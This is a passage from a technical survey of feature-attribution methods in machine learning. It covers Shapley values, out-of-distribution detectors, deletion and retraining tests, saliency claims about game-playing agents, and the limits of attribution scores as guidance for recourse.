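A removal score needs separate checks of whether the perturbed inputs are acceptable and whether the score predicts anything about the model. A method can pass one check and fail the other. Cohort Shapley uses only real people, but with very narrow ranges it gives every feature the same score. In the example of two equal features, marginal removal runs the model on impossible inputs but correctly shows that the model uses only the first.

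### Testing inputs against rules

The simplest way to check an input is against a list of static rules. Lee and colleagues use three kinds of rule from databases. Under a functional dependency, one column determines another, as age determines life stage. A domain constraint limits the values in one column according to another, so a customer in North America can only use US dollars, Canadian dollars or Mexican pesos. A denial constraint forbids a combination of values, such as "yes" in two columns that stand for different answers to the same question.

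Their program collects these rules from the database's design, the query that produced the table, and the data. Rules drawn only from the data can be coincidences. In the example with six loan applicants, no two people have the same transaction total, so the total appears to determine everyone's age. Users can inspect the rules before applying them.

A program can reject an input that breaks a rule, or repair it. Lee and colleagues use repair, so if a coalition keeps the age of 35, the program also sets the life stage to "middle". This changed the explanation for the 35-year-old whose application the model rejected. Ordinary Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first, with a score of 0.23. With the repair, life stage scored exactly zero and age ranked first. Sampling error did not cause the change, because both calculations covered every coalition.

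Once age is in the coalition, the repair also supplies the life stage, so adding life stage can't change the output. The zero therefore does not prove that the model ignores life stage.

### How much the rejected inputs matter

Analysts can report what share of the perturbed inputs they rejected or repaired, but this share is a poor guide to how much harm the invalid inputs do. With six applicants and 16 coalitions, marginal removal produces 96 inputs for the 35-year-old. Eight coalitions keep either age or life stage but not both, and in each of these, four of the six rows supply a value that does not fit the one kept. So 32 of the 96 inputs, a third, are invalid, but they do no harm if the model ignores life stage.

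In the example with three yes/no features, marginal removal runs the model on 56 inputs, only one of which is impossible. For the model $x_1 x_2 (1 - x_3)$, every score came entirely from that input.

It is more useful to calculate how far the rejected inputs could move a score. An analyst can do this without running the model on them, because their weights depend only on the data and the removal rule. Suppose the output is a probability between 0 and 1. In the three-feature example, the impossible input has a weight of 1/21 in the third feature's score, so it can shift that score by at most about 0.05. In the loan example, the invalid inputs have a total weight of 1/3 on each side of the subtraction that gives the score for age, so they could shift it by up to 0.33 in either direction, enough to reverse the sign of most scores.

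It also matters which inputs the program rejected. PAWN is missing only about 1% of its values, but the pieces without values include some that shield a king.

### Detectors and what they detect

Rules catch contradictions that somebody has written down or found in a table. Most strange photographs break no such rule, so researchers use detectors that estimate how far an input is from the training data.

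Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, considered discarding every perturbed image beyond some cut-off. They decided against it because users would struggle to choose the cut-off, and because images on the same side of it can still differ a great deal. Their program gives each image an inlier score instead:

$$s = \frac{h - h_{\text{grey}}}{h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{grey}}}$$

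Here $h$ measures how closely the image matches the best-fitting class, according to a second network. The original photograph scores 1 and a completely grey image scores 0. The program limits all other scores to that range, then multiplies the model's output on each perturbed image by $s$. Training the second network on four graphics processors took 68 minutes for a small dataset and 144 hours for ImageNet.

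Multiplying by $s$ has the same drawback as multiplying by a probability density, which joint baseline Shapley does. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 both before and after a patch covers some irrelevant grass. The ordinary occlusion score is 0. If the patch lowers the inlier score to 0.8, the corrected score is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18, although the patch did not change the model's probability for "dog".

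The detectors are also unreliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined two kinds. One uses a classifier's internal features to flag inputs that are far from the training data, and the other flags inputs to which the classifier assigns a label with low confidence. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested a feature-based detector on dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, and the detector rated a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

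More training does not remove this limit. On ImageNet, even a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the harder cases, and a real detector would not have both to train on.

A detector that depends on the model's own features is useful for checking removal scores because an impossible image that the network handles normally may do less harm than a possible image that it handles abnormally. But an analyst can't tell from the detector's output which of these has happened, or what kind of fault is involved. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily.

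### Deletion tests

The second check concerns the scores. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model does, but Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers measure this in several ways that are not equivalent. In one test, the scores only have to add up to the change in the output, which Shapley values do automatically.

A deletion test is more demanding. It removes the highest-scoring features first, and a small area under the output curve counts as success. An insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features first, so a large area is better. Both tests are still common, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single measure.

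Both tests run the model on perturbed inputs, so they have the same flaw they are meant to detect. If the model's output drops sharply because an image looks strange, that drop can inflate a region's score and then seem to confirm the score. If the output drops sharply wherever pixels are removed, almost any ranking of regions looks good.

The replacement value also affects which explanation scores best. Take the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ and the input (1, 5). If the test replaces removed features with 0, removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 5 and removing $x_1$ lowers it by 3, so $x_2$ should rank first. If the test instead uses the features' averages, say 0 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, removing $x_2$ changes nothing and $x_1$ should rank first. The test therefore gives better scores to explanations that use the same replacement values as it does.

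*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models in general. Occlusion is among the best possible methods when the test fills in zeros, but two methods based on gradients are best when it adds random noise. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel. The paper also compares more than 15 explanation methods on an ImageNet classifier, and their ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement value.

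The insertion ranking was more stable, but for a bad reason. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of the score came from images far outside the training distribution. Methods did well if they quickly made the image look normal again. Picard and colleagues also found that the replacements that removed the most information tended to produce the strangest images. Using an inpainting model did not solve this problem.

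Qiu and colleagues compared RISE with RISE+, their version that uses inlier scores. RISE covers a photograph with random masks and credits the pixels left visible when the output stays high. They tried to correct the deletion test by multiplying the output at each step by the inlier score, which reversed the result of the comparison on a dataset of everyday photographs.

| Classifier | Test | RISE | RISE+ |
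|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary deletion | 0.187 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-50 | Corrected deletion | 0.120 | 0.083 |
| VGG16 | Ordinary deletion | 0.106 | 0.136 |
| VGG16 | Corrected deletion | 0.072 | 0.059 |

Lower values are better, so RISE+ does worse in every ordinary comparison and better in every corrected one. But the corrected test is bound to favour RISE+, because both use the same inlier scores. A separate test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object, and RISE+ did slightly better for one classifier and slightly worse for the other.

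Even attribution methods designed to respect the data distribution are often evaluated with tests that ignore it. For example, *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) introduces scores supported by the data distribution, then evaluates them by masking features with random noise.

Results can also differ between datasets. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP's average rank correlation on a faithfulness test was 0.63 for California house prices and 0.29 for wine quality. Random scores would get about 0. A low correlation may mean that the attribution scores are poor or that the model behaves erratically on the altered inputs.

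### Removing pixels and retraining

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost in a deletion test is due to the images being unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network failed because it had never learned to use such images.

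Their test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Calculate a score for every pixel in every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

The further accuracy falls, the better the explanation method is supposed to be. Three widely used gradient-based methods did worse than random removal at every level of removal on all three datasets. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Two methods that combine many noisy maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random removal.

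### What retraining leaves behind

The main objection to ROAR is that retraining replaces the model. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the result indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which features a particular model uses.

In the example of two equal features, a correct explanation ranks $x_1$ first. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model uses $x_2$ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR rates the correct explanation poorly.

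Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. In that case, they suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more features are removed.

The researchers support ROAR with an experiment on artificial data, but the experiment can also be read as evidence against it. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the answer, and the researchers deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the other 12, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features.

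But all 16 features also contained a shared source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model would therefore have depended on those 12 features, and its accuracy fell because it lost information it used. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the answer, but the test without retraining came closer to measuring what the original model needed.

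ROAR may also favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards them. A likely reason is that a retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, whereas removing a solid block removes the neighbours too. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, which could explain part of those methods' advantage.

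### Keeping the best pixels instead

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes ROAR's surprising results partly to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features with large negative scores are removed last. These features often lie on the object, and a retrained network can use them to recognise it.

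A part of an object can get a negative score even if it supports the correct class. Suppose a network assigns "kite" and "eagle" a probability of 50% each, and a wing then adds 1 to the network's internal score for "kite" and 2 to its score for "eagle". The wing supports both classes, but the probability of "kite" falls to about 27%, so the wing gets a negative score for "kite".

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. If the explanation is good, the network should stay accurate. They also replace full retraining with a short adjustment of the network's final layer, which uses a tenth of the data and is about 100 times faster. Because the earlier layers do not change, the tested network stays closer to the original than it does in ROAR.

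Their overall measure is the gap between accuracy when the network keeps the highest-scoring pixels and accuracy when it loses the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. A larger gap is better.

| Data and network | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
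| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

On the first three datasets, all three methods had done worse than random removal under ROAR. Cai and colleagues treat the new ranking as evidence for their test because there are theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to do well. This is weak support, since a test is meant to check whether such expectations are right. When integrated gradients almost failed on the Swin transformer, Cai and colleagues looked for faults in the method, not the test. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-scored pixels and found that this barely distinguished between methods.

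The Shapley value, like integrated gradients, can give a feature a score of 0 even when the output depends on it. For example, the model $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ outputs 0 for both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), but changing only one feature makes the output 1. Integrated gradients gives both features 0. So does the Shapley value, because each feature adds 1 if it is changed first and subtracts 1 if it is changed second, and the Shapley value averages the two orders. Occlusion gives each feature −1, which shows that the output depends on both.

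### The right output by another route

An explanation can also score well on an insertion test by making the network reach its answer in a different way. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this "pathway rerouting". They demonstrated it with a program that searches directly for the pixel ranking with the best insertion score.

They then tested whether the score depended on the parts of the network behind the original prediction. A channel is one of the feature detectors in a layer. For each photograph, they switched off the most important channels one by one until the probability of the predicted class had fallen by half. They kept those channels off and repeated the insertion test:

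$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}$$

A high $\rho$ means that most of the score remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. Switching off the same number of random channels left $\rho$ at about 0.995, so losing channels alone did not explain the results.

| Ranking | Insertion, VGG16 | $\rho$, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | $\rho$, ResNet-50 |
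|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| Direct search | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Restricted search | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

The direct search had by far the best insertion scores, but about 80% of each score remained without the original channels. Starting from a black image, the search could also make the networks predict a requested class more than 90% of the time, although the image contained no evidence for that class. The restricted search blocks any step that would move the network's internal activity further from its activity on the original photograph. With this restriction, the search succeeded on black images only 0.1% of the time.

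This result is good evidence that a high insertion score does not prove an explanation faithful. The failure appeared when a program optimised the test itself, so it does not show that ordinary methods cause rerouting. The direct search also did worse on ordinary deletion scores than nearly every other method, which was some warning of the problem. The finding matters more as researchers begin to optimise these curves on purpose, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does.

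The measure also has limits. Switching off channels can create unnatural internal states, as in other ablation experiments. On a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked patches instead of channels, and the direct search's figure was 0.453, no higher than the 0.462 and 0.467 of two ordinary methods.

### Chess positions with known answers

All these tests are meant to judge explanations when the right answer is unknown, but the rules of chess can supply one. Mücke and Pfahler took their 30 million positions from Lichess games played in May 2021. They used only games that ended in checkmate and skipped the first ten moves.

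Besides the maps of attacked squares and of pieces essential to a checkmate, they published maps of the squares involved in legal moves. They call all three kinds "near ground-truth" because other explanations could be equally valid. For example, the absence of legal moves also explains a checkmate.

Even when the correct attribution map is known, the ranking of methods can depend on how their maps are compared with it. On checkmates, occlusion came closest to the reference map by correlation, but integrated gradients was much closer by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the maps.

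| Method | Correlation distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.05 | 10.2 |
| Input times gradient | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| Plain gradients | 0.53 | 14.2 |

Mücke and Pfahler name integrated gradients as the closest method on checkmates. However, doubling every score in a map changes its Euclidean distance from the reference but not its correlation with it. Since the reference contains only zeros and ones, a map with the right pattern but large scores is far from it by Euclidean distance. Correlation is the better measure of whether a map highlights the right pieces.

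The reference maps are also based on the rules of chess rather than on how the network works. In one checkmate, the gradient-based maps highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave low scores to two essential pawns. The network may have used the pawns without the maps showing it, or it may have learned that a queen near the king usually means checkmate, which its 99% accuracy does not rule out.

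### From a picture to a claim about behaviour

People usually go beyond reporting which pixels have high scores and say what the model has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers draw such conclusions about game-playing agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These made 46 claims, of which 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

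Some of the claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. For the other 43 claims, the survey shows only that their authors offered no support beyond the maps, not that the claims were false.

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues split them into three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should follow. They then changed the game and checked whether the map changed as the claim predicts. They distinguish three classes of intervention:

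| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Reflecting the scene in a mirror |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes unintentionally | Moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency methods distort the picture, for example by blurring a patch, and can produce frames that would never appear in the game. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game but keeps what the claim is about. A fat-hand intervention changes something relevant besides its target. Spinnato's program does this in chess when it removes a pawn and also passes the turn to the other side.

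Atrey and colleagues made their changes in Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. The game then draws the frame itself, so every frame is one it can produce. They tested one claim about Breakout and two about Amidar, using three kinds of saliency map.

### A tunnel, a score and some enemies

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel. A popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

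If the agent aims at tunnels in general, the bright area on the map should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways and reflected it, with and without the ball and paddle. The tunnel became less prominent on the map when it moved left and more prominent when it moved right. The map therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so it does not support that claim. The experiment measured the maps, not the agent's aim, so the agent could still aim at tunnels in some places.

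Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. One possible explanation is that the agent used the score as a guide to where it was in a familiar sequence of moves. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
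- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it at every step.

All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died earlier, but the score's brightness on the saliency map stayed close to its original pattern. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it gave almost no indication of when changing the score would hurt the agent's play.

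A frame the game can draw may still show a state that play cannot reach. A score that falls at every step should not occur in normal play, and the agent had probably never encountered one. Some of the lost reward may therefore come from the unfamiliar score disrupting the agent's behavior, rather than from the loss of information it normally uses.

The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. To someone watching the game, enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the maps, but measurements from 1,000 frames did not confirm this. Two of the five enemies showed weak but statistically significant correlations between distance and saliency, in opposite directions. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed significantly from zero.

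The experiments cover two games and one type of agent, a convolutional network trained with a single learning method. Atrey and colleagues picked the three claims after looking for popular or unusual patterns, so the failures do not show how often such claims are wrong. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. A simulator like Toybox makes this easy, but researchers without one can sometimes edit the frames by hand, for example to move the bricks in Breakout.

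## From a score to an action

A rejected loan applicant may learn that their number of open credit accounts counted most against them, and decide to close one. The applicant is assuming that the number of accounts makes a difference by itself, that a lower number would help, that they can change it without changing anything else that matters, and that a better output from the model would bring the result they want. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the attribution score is correct.

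### Two endgames with the same scores

Suppose a chess analyst counts a win for White as 1 and any other result as 0. In one endgame, White has two rooks against a bare king, and either rook alone is normally enough to force checkmate. In another, White has a bishop and a knight, which can force checkmate together but not separately.

| | Two rooks | Bishop and knight |
|---|---|---|
| Value with only the kings | 0 | 0 |
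| Value with either piece alone | 1 | 0 |
| Value with both pieces | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each piece | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if one piece disappears | 0 | 1 |

In the rook endgame, the first rook added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. In the bishop and knight endgame, the first piece contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each piece comes first in half of the orders, so all four pieces score 0.5. But White can still win after losing one rook, and can't after losing the bishop or the knight.

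Spinnato warns players about this gap. Occlusion avoids it, but it gives each of the two rooks a score of zero, and a player who gave up both rooks because of those scores would no longer be winning.

### Raising or lowering a feature

People can rarely delete a feature, but they can often raise or lower it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for some of the most popular attribution methods, a user who sees only the scores may do no better than guessing when deciding whether to raise or lower a feature.

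The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature. Suppose its values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the applicant's value is 0. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the applicant's output minus the average output. Consider two models:

$$\begin{aligned}
f(x) &= x - 3.125\,\max(0,\ |x| - 0.2)\\
g(x) &= -x - 3.125\,\max(0,\ |x| - 0.2)
\end{aligned}$$

Between −0.2 and 0.2 the last term is zero, so raising the feature raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Both models output 0 for the applicant. Outside that range, the last term lowers both outputs, which makes each model's average output −1. The score is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1 for both models, although the applicant should raise the feature under $f$ and lower it under $g$. Replacing 3.125 with another number changes the score, but it remains the same for both models, so the applicant cannot tell from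 any score whether to raise or lower the feature.

The general theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on some reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function and reference values. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with baseline or marginal removal meet both conditions.

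Bilodeau and colleagues also assume that the feature varies continuously around the person's value and that the reference data include some values outside the range of changes under study. Finally, they assume that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways inside that range and to follow straight-line pieces outside it, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. Linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case, and completeness then makes the score equal to the output minus the average output. Changing the model outside the range can give that average any value, so two models with opposite behaviour can have identical scores.

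A user who sees the same scores for both models must answer "raise it" with the same probability $t$ each time. The user is then right with probability $t$ for one model and $1 - t$ for the other. If sensitivity and specificity are the lowest probabilities of a correct answer when raising helps and when it does not, then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches exactly 1.

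This is a worst-case result. Every way of reading the scores fails on some models, but a user who knows that the model is linear can work out the right direction. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages over a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under a condition on the reference data, the sign of the score did not match the direction of the curve at $x = 1$ in a quarter to a half of cases.

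The experiments covered five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. The researchers moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see which direction raised the output, and took a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

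Part of this result comes from how the experiment turned scores into advice. Suppose a model is linear and a higher income always helps. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income, so the rule would advise them to lower it. A more careful user would first check whether the income was above or below the reference value. Integrated gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, which one would expect because no value can then be below the reference. The experiments are good evidence against reading a positive score as "more is better", but weaker evidence that the scores contain no useful information about these networks.

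### What a player or an applicant can change

Even a correct answer about the model may describe a change that nobody can make. In Spinnato's example, White's pawn on f4 has a negative score and blocks White's own rook, but White cannot simply remove it. The pawn can only move to f5, where it still blocks the rook, and moving it uses up White's turn. Black can then capture it with the pawn on e6 or g6, and the capturing pawn blocks the rook from f5 instead. In the earlier example, White did remove a knight and leave everything else in place, but doing so took four moves and Black's cooperation.

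Loan applicants face similar limits. They cannot become younger, raising their income takes time, and a new job may change several features at once. Researchers use "recourse" to mean a change that a person can make and that would alter the decision about them.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, define this idea precisely. A person with features $x$ can reach any input within a distance $\delta$ that satisfies constraints, such as that age can only increase. An attribution offers recourse if it points from $x$ towards a reachable input whose output meets a chosen target. This definition is easy to satisfy because only the attribution's direction matters.

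Many researchers also want explanations to be robust, meaning that a tiny change in the input never causes a sudden jump in the explanation. Fokkema and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee both properties for every model.

One of their examples is a website that checks profile photographs for contrast, inspired by van Erven's trouble getting a Dutch railway card. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person, and let the model output $x^2$. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can change $x$ by up to 1. Lightening the background by the full amount raises the output by

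$$(x+1)^2 - x^2 = 2x + 1$$

which is enough if $x$ is at least −0.25. By the same reasoning, darkening the background is enough if $x$ is at most 0.25. Below −0.25 the attribution must therefore be negative, for "darken", and above 0.25 it must be positive, for "lighten". If it never jumps, it must pass through zero somewhere in between. But an attribution of zero points nowhere, although at that input the user could succeed by going either way.

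The theorem extends this to any measure of success that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, provided that some change of output would satisfy the user and making no change would not always be enough. The permitted inputs must also contain a line segment longer than $\delta$. Under these conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method both offers recourse and avoids jumps. The result still holds if the person can change only a few features or move only in certain directions.

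The conflict does not arise for some models. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, each rejected input has a single nearest accepted input. Advice to move toward that input offers recourse whenever the person can reach the region, and it changes smoothly as the person's input changes. But if the accepted inputs lie outside a circle, someone near the centre can leave in any direction, and the shortest way out reverses as they cross the centre. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of options instead of a single direction.

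They put recourse ahead of robustness, which seems right, because two nearly identical applicants can receive different advice that works for both, and stable advice is no use to them if it fails. The theorem does not justify existing scores, though. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps that suggested no useful change, although darkening the background would have raised the contrast.

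### Why possible inputs are not enough

Restricting the perturbations to possible inputs does not remove either limit. In the example with $f$ and $g$, every value between −1 and 1 occurs in the data. There is only one feature, so marginal and conditional removal are the same, and both give each model a score of 1. The photograph example contains no impossible inputs either.

When several features are dependent, conditional Shapley values fall outside the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, because they give credit to features the model ignores and so are not linear in the sense the theorem requires. Falling outside the theorem does not make them a guide to action. If the features are independent, the two removal rules again give the same scores, and the theorem applies to both. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem covers any method that assigns a direction to each input, however the method computes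 it.

A Shapley value averages over the model's outputs for many inputs, most of them far from the person's own, so we cannot tell from it how the model behaves near that person's input.

Neither theorem covers removing chess pieces, because a piece's presence cannot vary continuously. The two endgames show a similar loss of information without relying on a theorem, and all their boards can be legal.

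### A better prediction and an unpaid loan

Suppose a lender's model treats many open accounts as a sign of risk, because past borrowers with many accounts often fell behind. Closing an account might then raise an applicant's predicted chance of repaying. But it would not raise the applicant's income or reduce their debts, so their real chance of repaying might stay the same. An applicant who only wants the loan would get it, but may then have a debt they cannot afford. A lender that advised every applicant to close accounts would approve more people without making them more likely to repay.

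In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler distinguish between the effect of changing a feature on the outcome and its effect on the model's prediction. They study the effect on the prediction, partly to detect models that rely on features with no causal effect. A high score for such a feature is a reason to distrust the model, but changing the feature would not change the outcome.

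They also draw on the statistician Paul Holland's distinction between the causes of effects and the effects of causes. We explain a result by finding what produced it, but to give advice we need to predict what a proposed change would do. Suppose a candidate lost an election by 10,000 votes, and ten separate issues each lost her 11,000. Shapley values would give each issue a tenth of the blame, yet fixing any one of them would have won her the election.

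### What causal versions of the Shapley value add

Several versions of the Shapley value use causal knowledge. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, suppose $x_1$ records whether a person has completed a course and $x_2$ whether they hold the certificate for it. Completing the course causes them to hold the certificate. One model outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for a person who has completed the course and holds the certificate.

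| Version | Model outputs $x_1$ | Model outputs $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) introduces scores that use conditional removal but drop the rule that features with equal contributions must score equally. The main version averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Here the course always comes first, so it receives all the credit. The scores use only possible inputs, so they are the same for both models.

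Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, change the value function instead. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes this function as the expected output after an intervention on the features in the coalition, and notes that the scores still meet all four of Shapley's conditions. The intervention changes the real feature and whatever that feature affects, not just a number typed into a program. For example, putting people through the course also gives them certificates, but handing out certificates doesn't change their training.

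To calculate the effect of handing out certificates, the method has to run the model on someone who has a certificate but didn't take the course. That input never occurs in the data, but the intervention would create it. We can therefore use causal knowledge to identify which impossible inputs matter for predicting the effect of an action. But the scores are still averages. For the model that outputs $x_2$, revoking the certificate would lower the output from 1 to 0, although the certificate scores only 0.25.

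Asymmetric values require the least knowledge of the causal order, because an analyst can use whatever part is known. Frye, Rowat and Feige tested them on a model that predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Much of the predictive effect of sex passes through later features such as occupation and working hours. This result is useful for investigating inequality, but it does not identify a change that would raise anyone's income.

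Reversing the order helps answer a different question. If women apply more often to competitive university departments, an auditor may regard department choice as a fair reason for different admission rates. Placing department before sex in every order credits sex only with the influence that department does not account for.

### Explaining one event

Counterfactual Shapley values explain a single event that has already happened. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (*Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, 2025) start from everything known about the case, replace some of its features with values that another case might naturally have had, and calculate how the outcome would have differed. They then average over possible replacements and divide the effect among the features using the usual Shapley weights.

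One of their examples is grass that is wet from both rain and a sprinkler. Changing either alone would leave the grass wet, so the effect appears only when both change. Suppose rain and sprinkling each happen on half of all days, independently. If both are replaced by their values on a random day, the grass is dry a quarter of the time. The joint effect is 0.25, split equally so that each cause scores 0.125. These scores reasonably explain why the grass is wet, but turning off the sprinkler alone would not have kept it dry.

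In an experiment with coloured digits, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim compared a standard classifier with one that saw only greyscale images. Colour and digit were strongly correlated, except that every zero was white. Conditional Shapley values were the same for both classifiers. Causal values correctly gave colour no credit in the greyscale classifier, but in the standard one they gave it some credit for zeros, even though changing a zero's hue has no effect. The researchers could calculate only ranges for the counterfactual values, and for zeros these ranges included the correct answer of no effect.

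The researchers had to use ranges because counterfactual values depend on a full model of how the data arise, and the data almost never determine that model. They also knew the causal structure of the coloured digits because they had built them, whereas a lender or a hospital usually does not know the causal structure behind its data.

### A large breakfast and a blood test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge to correct another kind of misleading score. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

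$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise. In this simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who does.

Breakfast still matters for interpreting the test. With a reading of 130, the chance of diabetes is about 97% if $C$ is 30 but about 0.2% if $C$ is 90, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a careless reader could take to mean that it protects against diabetes.

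For each feature $X_j$ and coalition $S$, cc-Shapley uses the contribution

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

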